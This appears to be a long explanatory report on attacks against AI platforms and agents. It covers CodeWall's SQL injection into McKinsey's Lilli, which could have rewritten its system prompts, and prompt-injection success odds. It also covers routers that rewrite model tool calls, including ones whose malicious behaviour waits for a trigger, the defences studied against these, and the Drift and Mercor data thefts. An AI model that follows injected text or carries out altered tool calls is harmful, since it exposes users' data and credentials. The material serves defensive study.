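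CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes a test in which CodeWall's AI agent started without a login. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses where software can send it requests. Twenty-two of them did not require a login, and one of those saved users' searches to the database. That endpoint handled the search terms safely but inserted the names of the data fields directly into a database command, which allowed an SQL injection, as in LiteLLM's gateway.

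CodeWall says that its agent gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours. The same database held Lilli's system prompts, which determined how Lilli answered questions, cited sources and what it refused to do. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have rewritten these prompts with a single command, without changing any code. The attacker might then have altered the advice that consultants received, or removed the rules against disclosing internal data.

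CodeWall says someone could have changed the prompts, but it does not claim to have changed them. It sells this kind of testing and was looking for customers when it published the report. CodeWall counted 95 model configurations, but a security director quoted by The Stack made the stronger claim of "95 writable system prompts".

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. With help from an outside forensics firm, McKinsey found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or clients' confidential information. The statement does not mention the system prompts or address whether an outsider could have changed them.

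The two accounts seem far apart because CodeWall lists 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files among the data it could reach. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, points out that CodeWall does not separate what it could have reached from what it accessed or copied. The agent may have counted millions of records while opening very few. CodeWall does say that it got live data back, including an employee identifier, but this would not contradict a statement about client data.

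Kiledjian finds the vulnerability credible, partly because McKinsey confirmed it, but says the evidence for its full extent is incomplete. He also disputes CodeWall's claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail". A company could detect the edit if it records changes to its database or keeps earlier versions of its prompts, though CodeWall's claim would be true of a company that does neither.

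Kiledjian regards the break-in as an ordinary web security failure. The method did not depend on AI, but the consequences did, because Lilli took its rules from the database. Editing the database would have let an attacker change how Lilli behaved for everyone who used it. In a conventional application, an attacker with the same access can falsify records, but the program continues to follow its code.

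### How many attempts the attacker gets

Published results on how often models follow hostile content are hard to compare without the number of attempts the attacker had. Park reports results for 13 leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in a test where hidden text in a passport image was meant to make an identity-checking agent disclose other customers' records. The attack fully or partly succeeded against models from nearly every vendor. Park does not give success rates by model or the number of attempts, so the results show that the weakness is widespread but not which models resist it best.

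The number of attempts matters because a stranger can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

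These figures are calculated, not measured on any model. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a message once will probably refuse an exact copy. An attacker who varies the wording or learns from each failure can do better than repetition alone suggests. A company can reduce the attacker's chances by limiting submissions or investigating the first suspicious one. The attacker may also be unable to tell whether an attempt worked, for example when a form never returns an answer.

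Even so, a model that refuses 99.9% of injection attempts is much safer in some workflows than in others. An agent that reads only documents written by employees may never receive a malicious one, while an agent that processes submissions from a public form could receive a thousand in an afternoon.

### Whether more resistant models would remove the problem

In the opinion piece *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, RK (2026) argues that the model is rarely the weak point. RK lists prompt injection, excessive permissions and missing logs among the risks that would remain if a company switched to a more capable and better-aligned model, because they come from the system around the model.

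This is clearly right for permissions and logs, but it goes too far for hostile content, because EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the attack on the customers table each succeeded only because a model followed instructions in a stranger's text. A more resistant model would make all three less likely. If the success rate per attempt fell from 10% to 0.1%, the chance that an attacker limited to ten attempts would succeed at least once would fall from 65% to 1%.

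However, better judgement cannot make up for missing information. Suppose an order record includes the line "customer has moved, send all correspondence to the new address". The agent should follow it if a member of staff wrote it after a phone call, but if a stranger typed it into the delivery box, following it could send a customer's details to a thief. If the platform discards the origin of its text, even a model with perfect judgement cannot tell which case it is dealing with.

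Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which the agent gives text from a tool the same authority as the user. Only a record of the text's origin, such as their provenance graph, would show that this had happened.

Microsoft (2025) also supplements the model with detection tools, which can make mistakes, and fixed rules that block known methods of exfiltration whatever the model produces. These rules block malicious links and images, for example, according to Cyber Security News. An attacker cannot make fixed rules less reliable by trying many different wordings, but the rules cover only the methods that someone has thought of. EchoLeak got past two such rules by using a link format that one did not cover and a Microsoft service that the other allowed.

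Making a model more resistant to hostile content may also make an attacker's changes to its system prompt more effective. One way to make a model resistant is to train it to put the operator's instructions ahead of anything it reads in an email or a record. A model trained this way would also put the attacker's changes ahead of a user's objections.

The model might still refuse an obviously harmful instruction, such as one to send every customer record to an unknown address. But an attacker could change the shop's refund limit, or tell a consulting firm's assistant to favour a particular supplier. Operators write instructions like these all the time, so the model would have no reason to refuse them.

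## Changing model outputs in transit

An attacker can also change the model's answer on its way back, without altering the prompt or the model. In the refund workflow, the model might correctly output a request to look up order 48213, and an attacker who controls the gateway could replace the number before the platform runs the lookup. The attacker could also add a request to the finished reply for the customer to confirm her card details on an unfamiliar website. The model provider's records would contain the correct answer, and the altered one would look normal when it reached the platform.

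Output manipulation means changing a model's answer or tool call after the model produces it and before it is used. Training a model to resist hostile text helps against prompt injection, where such text leads the model to give a bad answer, but it cannot prevent someone from changing a good answer after the model has given it.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a response as *r = (x, c)*, where *x* is the text a person reads and *c* is the set of tool calls the software runs. On a direct connection, the software receives the *c* the model produced. Through an intermediary, it receives some *c′*, which it runs if the format is valid, with no way to check that *c′ = c*.

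They tried this on the Agent Security Bench, a set of test tasks for agents in ten jobs. Rewriting one field redirected the agents on 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection on the same models. They point out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because only an injection has to persuade the model. A rewrite is also harder to set up, since the attacker needs a place on the path between the model and the platform, while an injection may need only a web form.

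### Why encryption does not prevent it

Encryption protects an answer only as far as the gateway, which decrypts it and can change the text before sending it on. The platform accepts the gateway's certificate because it is genuine and matches the address the company chose. Stricter certificate checks would not detect the change, since they only confirm that the platform has reached the right gateway.

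Providers could digitally sign each response with a private key, which would let anyone with the matching public key check that the response had not changed since. But in *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues reported that no provider enforced such a check between its model and the customer. They also sent altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and none verified that the response was intact.

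Gateways can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a commentary on the study, repeats its example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator. The aggregator sends requests through the routing service OpenRouter, which passes them to the company running the model. Each intermediary can read and change the traffic, but the developer has chosen only the reseller.

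### What 428 routers did

Liu and colleagues tested whether anyone abuses this position. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from online shops built with Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities.

According to Crosley, the team opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it on tasks that called for shell commands, software installation and file edits. They ran every returned tool call in a sandbox and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new programs. A separate analysis agent then sorted the suspicious cases into harmless rewriting, possible malice and confirmed malice.

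The team counted a router as injecting code only if it turned a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control. They also planted their own login keys for Amazon's cloud service and the private key to their own cryptocurrency wallet in the traffic as bait. A cloud key counted only if somebody later used it.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
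| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Led to theft from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Injection occurred at 3.6% of paid routers and 2.0% of free ones. The paid figure reflects a single case, which is too little evidence to show that paid routers are riskier, but enough to show that paying does not guarantee protection from injection.

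The two routers with triggers show that testing a supplier can miss malicious behavior. One did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other altered tool calls only when the agent was running without human approval on a project written in Rust or Go. A company that sent ten trial requests would have found nothing wrong with either. Liu and colleagues could have missed other triggers in the same way, so their sample contained at least nine malicious routers.

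The count of stolen keys is also a minimum, because the team learned of a theft only when someone used a bait key. A router can copy a key without changing the traffic, so an operator who kept the keys for later, or sold them to a buyer who waited to use them, would have gone unnoticed.

### Strangers' traffic on the decoys

An honest router can still expose its customers if it buys access from a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues studied this risk by supplying the unsafe access themselves.

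Liu and colleagues first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Strangers ran 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) through it, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, someone unconnected with routing, or a longer chain of resellers had used the key.

For the larger study, the researchers set up deliberately insecure routers at 20 domains and 20 other internet addresses. The routers drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Other people's routing services then began to send real traffic through them, about 2 billion tokens. This traffic contained 99 credentials and came from 440 Codex sessions across 398 projects or machines. They kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

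They could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was set to run tool calls without asking anyone, so even a crude alteration would have taken effect. The developers could not have seen the decoys in their own settings.

The 91% figure describes people who use cheap resold access to a coding agent, and there is no reason to expect the same figure in a company's customer service department. But the refund workflow also has to run its tool calls without approval, because it answers forms at night when nobody is watching.

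### From resold access to company platforms

Most of the 428 routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones. The study left out enterprise gateways and invitation-only services. It therefore shows what an intermediary can do and that some do it, but not how common the abuse is among the platforms that large companies run.

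A company that buys directly from a model provider and runs its own gateway avoids the risk from resellers, but someone could still take over the gateway or change where the platform sends its requests.

Cohen and Fogel demonstrated the diversion on n8n. They began with control of the n8n process, which gave them the key to the credential store. Along with each AI provider's key, n8n stores the address where it sends that provider's requests. They changed this address to that of their own server, which forwarded each request to the real provider and returned the real answer. The workflows finished normally, and the small delay was within the usual variation. n8n did not check whether the server's certificate was the one expected from that provider.

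The server recorded the provider keys, prompts and answers. It returned every answer unchanged, so the demonstration proves only interception, but a server in that position could also have altered the answers. The new address was stored in n8n's database and survived restarts, so a company that fixed the original flaw and restarted n8n would still have been sending its prompts to the attacker.

Cohen and Fogel write that monitoring later in the workflow cannot detect the diversion, which is true of tools that check only whether workflows succeed. A company could still detect it by comparing the stored addresses with those the providers publish, or prevent it with a firewall that lets the platform connect only to approved addresses.

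A self-hosted gateway can change model outputs just as a resold one can. *Худший кошмар параноика стал реальностью* (Antipov, 2026), a June article in the Russian security press, reported a LiteLLM flaw that could let an attacker replace a model's answers with their own code. Whoever poisoned the March and October LiteLLM releases could have done the same on any gateway that installed them, although the known malware targeted credentials.

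### What agents do with an altered tool call

An altered tool call causes harm only if the agent runs it. Fu, Li and colleagues tracked whether agents ran such calls in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026). They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, split equally among running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software. They then replayed recorded sessions on three real programming tasks and inserted one malicious call into each replay, for 1,200 runs per configuration. They disguised the calls in ways that ranged from replacing the whole response to regenerating it so that the model's explanation matched the malicious action.

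Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls, however they were disguised. Their more cautious settings did not help. In planning mode, Claude Code should only read files, but this restriction is an instruction to the model, and calls inserted by the router do not come from the model. Some settings have a model review risky actions before they run, but the review requests went through the same router.

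The figure of zero does not apply to developers who approve each command. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode because it would have introduced human decisions. In their worked example, an agent fixing a bug in a code-formatting tool suddenly downloaded a script from the internet and ran it. An attentive person might well have stopped it. They also ran each combination of task and malicious call only once.

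When model outputs were changed in transit, the share of tasks Claude Code completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on which of four models it was connected to. People who looked only at the results would have had little evidence of the changes.

An attentive person would also miss some alterations. Luo and colleagues took correct repairs to Django, a popular framework for building websites, and changed one edit in each to introduce a security weakness. Over 60 runs, a hidden security test failed 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% without tampering. The share of repairs that passed the ordinary tests fell only from about 60% to 52%. In a trial with Claude Code, one changed line removed a protection against malicious scripts in web pages. The code still passed all the ordinary tests, and the agent reported a verified fix.

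The refund agent has the same difficulty, although it writes no code. An order number belonging to another customer is as well-formed as the right one, and a $400 refund looks much like a $40 refund.

### Checks a company can make on its own

The defences differ in whether they protect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the answer, or secrecy, meaning that the intermediary cannot read it.

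| Defence | Protects integrity | Protects secrecy | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Against calls that break a rule | No | Rules that cover the harmful cases |
| Anomaly screening | Partly | No | Altered calls looking unusual |
| Logging | No, but helps an investigation | No | Storage beyond the intermediary's reach |
| Provider-signed responses | Yes, for the signed parts | No | The provider, and a public key from a safe source |
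| Attested gateway | Yes, between platform and provider | Yes, except for sizes, timing and similar details | Sound hardware and audited code |

A "fail-closed" policy gate checks each tool call against a list of what is permitted and blocks everything else. Liu and colleagues built one that stopped shell commands that downloaded from unlisted sites or installed unlisted software. Crosley reports that the gate blocked all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1.0% of 1,000 harmless commands. An attacker who knew about the gate could put the malicious code on a permitted site, and every sample got through when this was tested.

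Fu and colleagues tried a similar list, which stopped only 30.8% to 44.1% of malicious calls. The samples explain much of the difference. All of Liu and colleagues' samples involved a changed download address or package name, the two things the gate checks. In Fu and colleagues' set, 123 of the 400 samples created or edited files instead of running a command, and many of the commands evidently involved neither an unlisted site nor an unlisted package. Between 30% and 44% of the calls the list blocked were harmless, so developers would have been tempted to switch it off.

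The researchers also had a separate model review each call, this time over a direct connection that bypassed the router. It stopped 39.1% to 64.4% of attacks, depending on the model and the disguise. File edits never reached the reviewer, which probably lowered these figures.

Anomaly screening scores each tool call on features such as risky commands or random-looking text. Liu and colleagues' version flagged 89.0% of plain injections, 50.0% of those that swapped one software package for another, and 50.9% of those that activated only when triggered. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, so if one call in 10,000 were malicious, a company would have to review about 670 false alarms to have a good chance of finding it. At a stricter setting that flagged 1% of harmless calls, screening caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost none of the package swaps.

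Liu and colleagues' results for these defences all come from samples their own software generated, so the results are better evidence of how the defences fail than of how often they would succeed against a real attacker.

A log shows afterwards which sessions went through a bad router and which credentials were in them, though it cannot stop an altered call. It takes little storage, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. A company can also compare its records with the provider's bill. Luo and colleagues note that a router uses roughly twice as many tokens on a turn when it has the model reword its answer to fit an alteration. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) applies the same idea to resold access, checking account records and public interfaces for discrepancies. Such comparisons can reveal that something is wrong, but they cannot prove which model answered or what happened in transit.

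### Signed responses

Email has had a similar problem for decades, because messages pass through servers that neither the sender nor the recipient controls. In the usual remedy, DomainKeys Identified Mail, the sender's mail system signs selected parts of each message. Luo and colleagues adapted this method to tool calls in their system, sign-c.

A signature over the exact characters of a response would fail too often. Gateways reorder fields and change spacing for innocent reasons, and any such change would invalidate it. Sign-c therefore first reduces the response to a standard form that contains only the tool calls, their details and order, and the reason the model stopped. The provider's side then signs

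*b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩*

Here *q* is the request, *c* is the set of tool calls, κ puts each into standard form, and *H* is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if its input does. The session *s* and turn *t* stop an attacker from reusing an old signed answer, and the hash of the request stops them from attaching the answer to a different request.

A small program next to the agent recomputes *b* from what it received and refuses the call if the signature does not match. It also holds a list of the providers that sign, because otherwise a router could delete the signature and the agent would treat the call as one that was never signed. The program has to get both the public key and this list through a channel the router does not control.

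In the tests, sign-c rejected every altered tool call. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model responses that took a median of 17.8 seconds. It wrongly rejected none of 694 clean responses, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Luo and colleagues did not test gateways that reassemble streamed answers or translate between providers' formats, and translation is one of the main reasons companies use a gateway. They also ran the signing component themselves because no provider took part.

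Sign-c does not cover ordinary text. In the refund workflow, the lookup is a tool call, so changing the order number would invalidate the signature. But the model drafts the reply to the customer as text, which the platform then emails, so a line added in transit asking for her card details would go undetected. The shop could close this gap by having the model send the email through a tool call, with the email's text as an argument.

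Signing a response also does not keep the exchange secret. By the time the provider signs its answer, the router has read the prompt, including any passwords or customer records in it. Sign-c includes an optional layer that encrypts the body of each message and leaves only the routing information readable, but this too requires a component on the provider's side.

### Whether providers sign tool calls

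No major provider appears to offer signatures that a customer could use in this way. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) reviews four vendors. Anthropic signs the reasoning blocks its models return, and Google attaches a signature that also covers tool calls. OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock do not sign individual calls.

The signatures from Anthropic and Google let each provider check that earlier reasoning is genuine when an application sends it back as part of a longer conversation. Customers have no public key with which to do the same check. A router could therefore change a tool call before the platform runs it, and the platform could not detect the change from the existing signatures.

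Some smaller services do sign their answers, according to their own documentation. Eigen Labs' *Verify Signature* describes a signature on every response that covers the model's name, the prompt and the output. Phala's *verify signature* explains how customers can check signed receipts for the exact request and response that passed through its gateway. A receipt is evidence only of what the gateway did. Customers have to check separate evidence about the model provider behind it, and that evidence is not available for every provider.

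*AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a common format for a seal that would be attached to each response, showing which model produced it and who was authorised to run it. The proposal is an individual's draft for the internet standards process. Anybody can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing.

*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* points to incentives as the obstacle to large providers signing their responses, arguing that a workable defence has to benefit users, routers and providers at every stage of its adoption. A provider that signs its responses mainly protects customers who reach it through somebody else's service. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Luo and colleagues estimate that a provider would need one pair of keys and one signature per response, and could begin without waiting for competitors.

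### Attested gateways

Xie and colleagues designed AEGIS, a gateway that needs no help from the provider. It handles all the readable text inside an enclave, a part of the machine that the processor isolates from everything else on it, so even the server's owner cannot look inside.

The customer still needs to know which program is running in the enclave. The operator publishes the source code, and the customer reviews it, builds it and records the fingerprint of the result. At the start of each session, the hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint of the running program, a step called attestation. A small program on the customer's side compares the two fingerprints and sends nothing until they match.

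The enclave forwards requests and responses unchanged, and it sends requests only to provider addresses written into its program. The rest of the gateway, which chooses accounts and counts tokens, runs outside the enclave. Changing an address stored there, as Cohen and Fogel did in n8n, would not divert the text to an attacker.

For a small request, AEGIS took a median of 5.7 milliseconds. An ordinary relay running the same code took 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave added 2.0. The delay grew with request size, to 52 milliseconds for one megabyte and 183 for four. These delays are small when a model takes a second or more to answer. In tests with three real providers, all 300 requests succeeded.

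AEGIS blocked all the attacks that Liu and colleagues described, including the silent copying of credentials. It is the only one of these defences that protects secrecy without the provider's cooperation. It also protects streamed answers as they arrive, which matters because a signature at the end of an answer comes too late if the agent has already acted on the beginning.

These protections depend on the hardware and on the review of the code. Xie and colleagues do not cover physical attacks on the processor or attacks that infer secrets from its behaviour, and researchers have broken other enclaves in both ways. The code that customers must review is only 851 lines long. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in it, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. Attestation does not rule out faults in a program, so the two that Codex missed are a reason for caution.

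The operator also still sees the length and timing of each message. For streamed answers, this can be enough to reconstruct some of the text, and a gateway's operator is better placed to try it than an outside eavesdropper. AEGIS also does not translate between providers' formats, because that would change the text. A company that uses its gateway for this would have to convert the formats elsewhere.

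Other designs give the customer more proof, but they have been tested less or add more delay. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) adds a signed record of the route, the price and the complete response, which would help in a billing dispute. Wang and Tian tested it on 30 live requests. *VeriRouter* (2026) lets a router prove, without revealing its private data, that it chose a model by the agreed rules. This adds 4.08 seconds if the router chooses again at every turn, or 0.11 seconds if it keeps one choice for the whole session.

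### When the attacker controls the platform

Signatures and enclaves protect the path between the provider and the platform. An attacker who controls the platform's process can turn off signature checking and change the model's answer after it arrives intact.

The shop could move the check of the provider's signature to a separate server in front of the order database, which would refuse any lookup the model had not requested. The platform could then no longer alter the order number in a signed call.

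But the platform also writes the prompts. An attacker who controlled it could tell the model that a customer was asking about somebody else's order, and the model would produce the lookup with a valid signature. The database server could confirm which prompt the model had answered, but not what the customer had typed into the form.

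## Theft of production data and training data

An attacker who makes the platform look up somebody else's order gets one customer's details. With the platform's database password, the same attacker could copy the whole order table. The attacker can also use the platform to find copies of that data that the company has forgotten about.

### What there is to steal

Live records are the obvious target. In the shop, these are current orders, addresses and payments, sorted into columns. The records also contain free text, which can be more useful to a thief than the columns. In August 2025, attackers stole the text of customer support cases from Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services (Cloudflare, 2025). Customers with a technical problem sometimes paste keys into a support ticket, even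 though Cloudflare does not ask for them.

A platform that retrieves documents for its prompts usually keeps a copy of them in a vector store, as readable passages. Anyone with the vector store's password can read the passages copied from a memo about redundancies, even if only five people can open the folder that holds the original.

Stored prompts and logs are easier to overlook. A thief who copies a year of logs gets much of the order table without the database password. Logs can also outlast the records they came from. If the shop deletes a customer's account at her request, her messages stay in the log until someone deletes them separately.

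Some companies also keep datasets for fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on their own examples. A dataset for the refund agent would pair customers' messages with good replies. It would contain personal data unless someone had removed it, and would show how the company wants its model to behave. Such datasets are often ordinary files in cloud storage, so a cloud key stolen from the platform's credential store may be enough to download them.

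### How production data becomes training data

The shop could end up with customer records in a training set without deciding to put them there. Suppose it turns on full logging to find out why some refunds fail. A few months later, a developer wants a cheaper model to write the replies and notices that the logs contain 200,000 replies from a better one. The developer exports the logs, keeps the conversations that ended without a complaint, and saves them as pairs of prompts and replies. Each prompt still includes whatever the platform pasted into it, such as the order record with the customer's name and address.

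The customer's address is now in the database, the log and the training file, and a model provider will also have a copy if the shop uploads the file there. The database may restrict who can read which rows and record each query, but the training file has only the protection of its folder. The developer could remove names and addresses first, but finding them all in free text is hard.

Plaintiffs suing Mercor, the training-data supplier affected by the poisoned LiteLLM releases, allege a similar kind of reuse. They accuse the company of using recorded interviews with job candidates to train AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Mercor disputes the lawsuits' claims and calls them speculative.

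### Stolen datasets and memorised examples

An outsider can sometimes recover training examples without access to the platform. Models memorise some of the text they train on, especially text that appears many times, and can reproduce it word for word. Anyone who can prompt a model can supply the opening of a likely passage and see whether the model completes it. They can also collect a lot of output and search it for names, addresses and keys.

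An attacker who extracts training data by querying the model gets only fragments, cannot choose which examples the model memorised, and may be unable to tell a real address from an invented one. A thief who copies the dataset gets every example exactly as the company saved it. Better security on the platform protects the dataset, but it does not prevent extraction from a model that has already memorised part of it and that strangers can query.

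In EchoLeak and ForcedLeak, the model passed on text that the surrounding software had just retrieved. Neither attack depended on memorisation, so both could have worked on a model that had never trained on any of the company's data.

### One reply at a time, or the whole table

How fast an attacker can take data depends largely on whether the data has to pass through the model. Suppose the shop has five million customer records of 2 kilobytes (KB) each, or 10 gigabytes (GB) in all, and an attacker wants to copy them all.

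With prompt injection, the attacker might have the model write the records into its replies. A reply of 8 KB holds four records, so the attacker needs

*10 GB ÷ 8 KB = 1,250,000 replies*

At one reply per second, running continuously, that takes about two weeks. The model would also have to produce 2.5 billion tokens, at roughly four characters each, which might increase the shop's bill enough for it to notice.

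With the stored database credential, the attacker can log in and copy the table directly. Ten gigabytes is 80,000 megabits, so on a line that carries 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) the copy takes

*80,000 ÷ 100 = 800 seconds*

or about 13 minutes. To keep up, the model would have to send more than 1,500 replies a second. These are rough figures, since a busy database may be slower than the line and many companies have faster lines.

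The two-week figure assumes that the model writes out every record. If the agent has a tool for exporting a table, the model only has to write a short tool call, and the platform moves the data. The length of the call need not grow with the number of records. Adding such a tool therefore removes the main limit on how much data a successful injection can take.

Even a slow route is fast enough to steal small secrets. A hundred 40-character access tokens total 4 KB, which is half of one reply. If one of them grants access to the order database, the attacker can switch to the 13-minute method.

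### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, an intruder stole data through Drift, Salesloft's chat agent. The intruder used stolen access tokens to open customers' Salesforce accounts directly, and so did not need to deceive Drift's model.

The Record reports that an intruder had access to a Salesloft GitHub account from March to June, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either system, or why the tokens were in the Amazon environment. Drift needed usable tokens to work unattended, but that does not explain how an intruder could read them.

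Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch, and it has published a detailed timeline of the theft:

1. On 12 August, the intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with the Salesloft integration's credential and listed the types of record in it.
2. On 13 and 14 August, the intruder studied how Cloudflare organised its support cases and confirmed that this was a production system. The intruder also looked up how many requests Salesforce would allow. Cloudflare believes this was to avoid detection.
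3. On 16 August, after nearly two days without activity, the intruder counted the cases.
4. On 17 August, the intruder logged in from a new address and started a bulk export. It took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. The intruder deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

A 100 Mbit/s line could carry about 2.5 GB in that time, though Cloudflare does not give the size of the export. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the theft.

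*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, reports that the intruder queried victims' data on customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the results for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Google's researchers judged that the intruder's main aim was to steal credentials.

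Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. A week later, Salesforce announced that it had disabled the connection to Drift, and on 28 August it disabled the connections to all other Salesloft products. Salesforce wrote in its advisory that the incident "did not stem from a vulnerability within the core Salesforce platform", and Larsen and colleagues agree. Salesforce had accepted valid tokens for an application that its customers had approved, so its software had no flaw to patch.

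The theft extended beyond Salesforce. By 28 August, Google had confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift's tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token they had connected to the service as potentially compromised.

### Why the logins looked normal

An access log typically records which account logged in, whether the login succeeded and what the account requested. At Cloudflare, the account belonged to an approved integration, the credential was genuine, and the bulk export was a standard Salesforce feature. Monitoring for wrong passwords or unfamiliar users would not have detected the theft.

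An FBI notice covered both the Drift theft and a separate campaign in which criminals persuaded employees to approve a malicious application. The FBI warned that in the second campaign, the application's activity can look as though it comes from a trusted integration, because Salesforce itself issues the tokens. The warning applies even more strongly to the Drift theft, because the stolen tokens did belong to a trusted integration.

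The logs still contained clues. Larsen and colleagues list the names the intruder's software gave when it connected, including "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", and the network addresses it used. Most of the addresses belonged to Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. At Cloudflare, however, the intruder first logged in from an address in Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran, so the address may not have stood out. A chat agent would have had little reason to count every support case and then export them all, but only someone who knew what the integration normally did could have noticed that. The intruder also deleted the export job, which hid the main evidence, so Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs.

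Someone who steals the shop's database password and uses it from another computer would leave similar traces. An attacker who queries the database from inside the platform's own process would leave fewer, because the account, address and software would be the usual ones. Only the number, timing and content of the queries would differ from normal.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce data that improves AI models. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. An intruder at Mercor might therefore learn about several competing laboratories, as well as steal the specialists' personal records.

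In June 2026, after an investigation with outside experts, Mercor wrote to the people whose information an intruder had taken. Its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that the LiteLLM malware gave the intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. Mercor calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool" in the notice, which better describes the Trivy scanner.

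The intruder had access for most of a week, long after the Python Package Index had quarantined the poisoned releases. Either the stolen credentials or the second program that the malware installed could have allowed this, and Mercor does not say which did.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen about 4 terabytes (TB) of data, including 939 GB of source code and a 211 GB user database (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). The remaining 3 TB supposedly came from file storage containing video interviews and passports, according to TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach*.

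| | What Mercor has confirmed | What Lapsus$ claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | Some data, with no total given | About 4 TB |
| Personal data | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A user database, video interviews and passports |
| Way in | Malware in LiteLLM | Mercor's private network |

Some evidence supports the group's account. Nolan reports that the group published samples, which appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors in conversation with Mercor's AI systems. TechInformed points out that Mercor's documents describe storing interview recordings and transcripts. The period of access was also long enough to copy 4 TB, which would take about 3.7 days at 100 Mbit/s. But even if the samples are genuine, they would not show that the group had all 4 TB.

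Later reports made the figure look more certain than it was. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) presents the 4 TB as Mercor's own finding, although it attributes the breakdown of that total to court filings and the hackers. *Mercor Data Breach*, a case summary by the law firm Hausfeld, says the complaint took its figures from public reporting, so the court filings add little independent evidence.

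Mercor (2026) said in its June update that no employee data was affected and that it had no evidence of anyone using the experts' data for fraud. Mercor's phrase "very limited subset" is vague and could make the breach sound smaller than it was, because a small share of nearly five million people can still be a large number. One class action alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, which would be less than 1% of the total.

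### Whether the intruder took training data

Mercor has not said whether any training datasets were among the downloads. It describes the effect on customers' information as "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. This is some reassurance, but an unknown number of other customers may have had work on Mercor's systems.

In April, Nolan described unconfirmed reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, suggested that a laboratory's methods might matter more than the data. These would include how it selects examples, instructs the people who label them, and plans its training. A competitor could learn much of this from instructions and internal messages without obtaining a finished dataset.

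A Meta spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that the company had paused its projects with Mercor and was investigating the breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects running, The Next Web reports. In June, Mercor said that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months. It did not name the laboratories, but if Meta was among them, Meta's pause had ended.

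The lawsuits mostly concern people's personal information. The class action that alleges 40,000 victims was filed in federal court in Northern California on 1 April. It accuses Mercor of inadequate security, particularly of relying on LiteLLM without monitoring it well enough. Other plaintiffs object to how Mercor handled data before the breach, including its alleged use of interviews for training.

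### From stolen credentials to stored data

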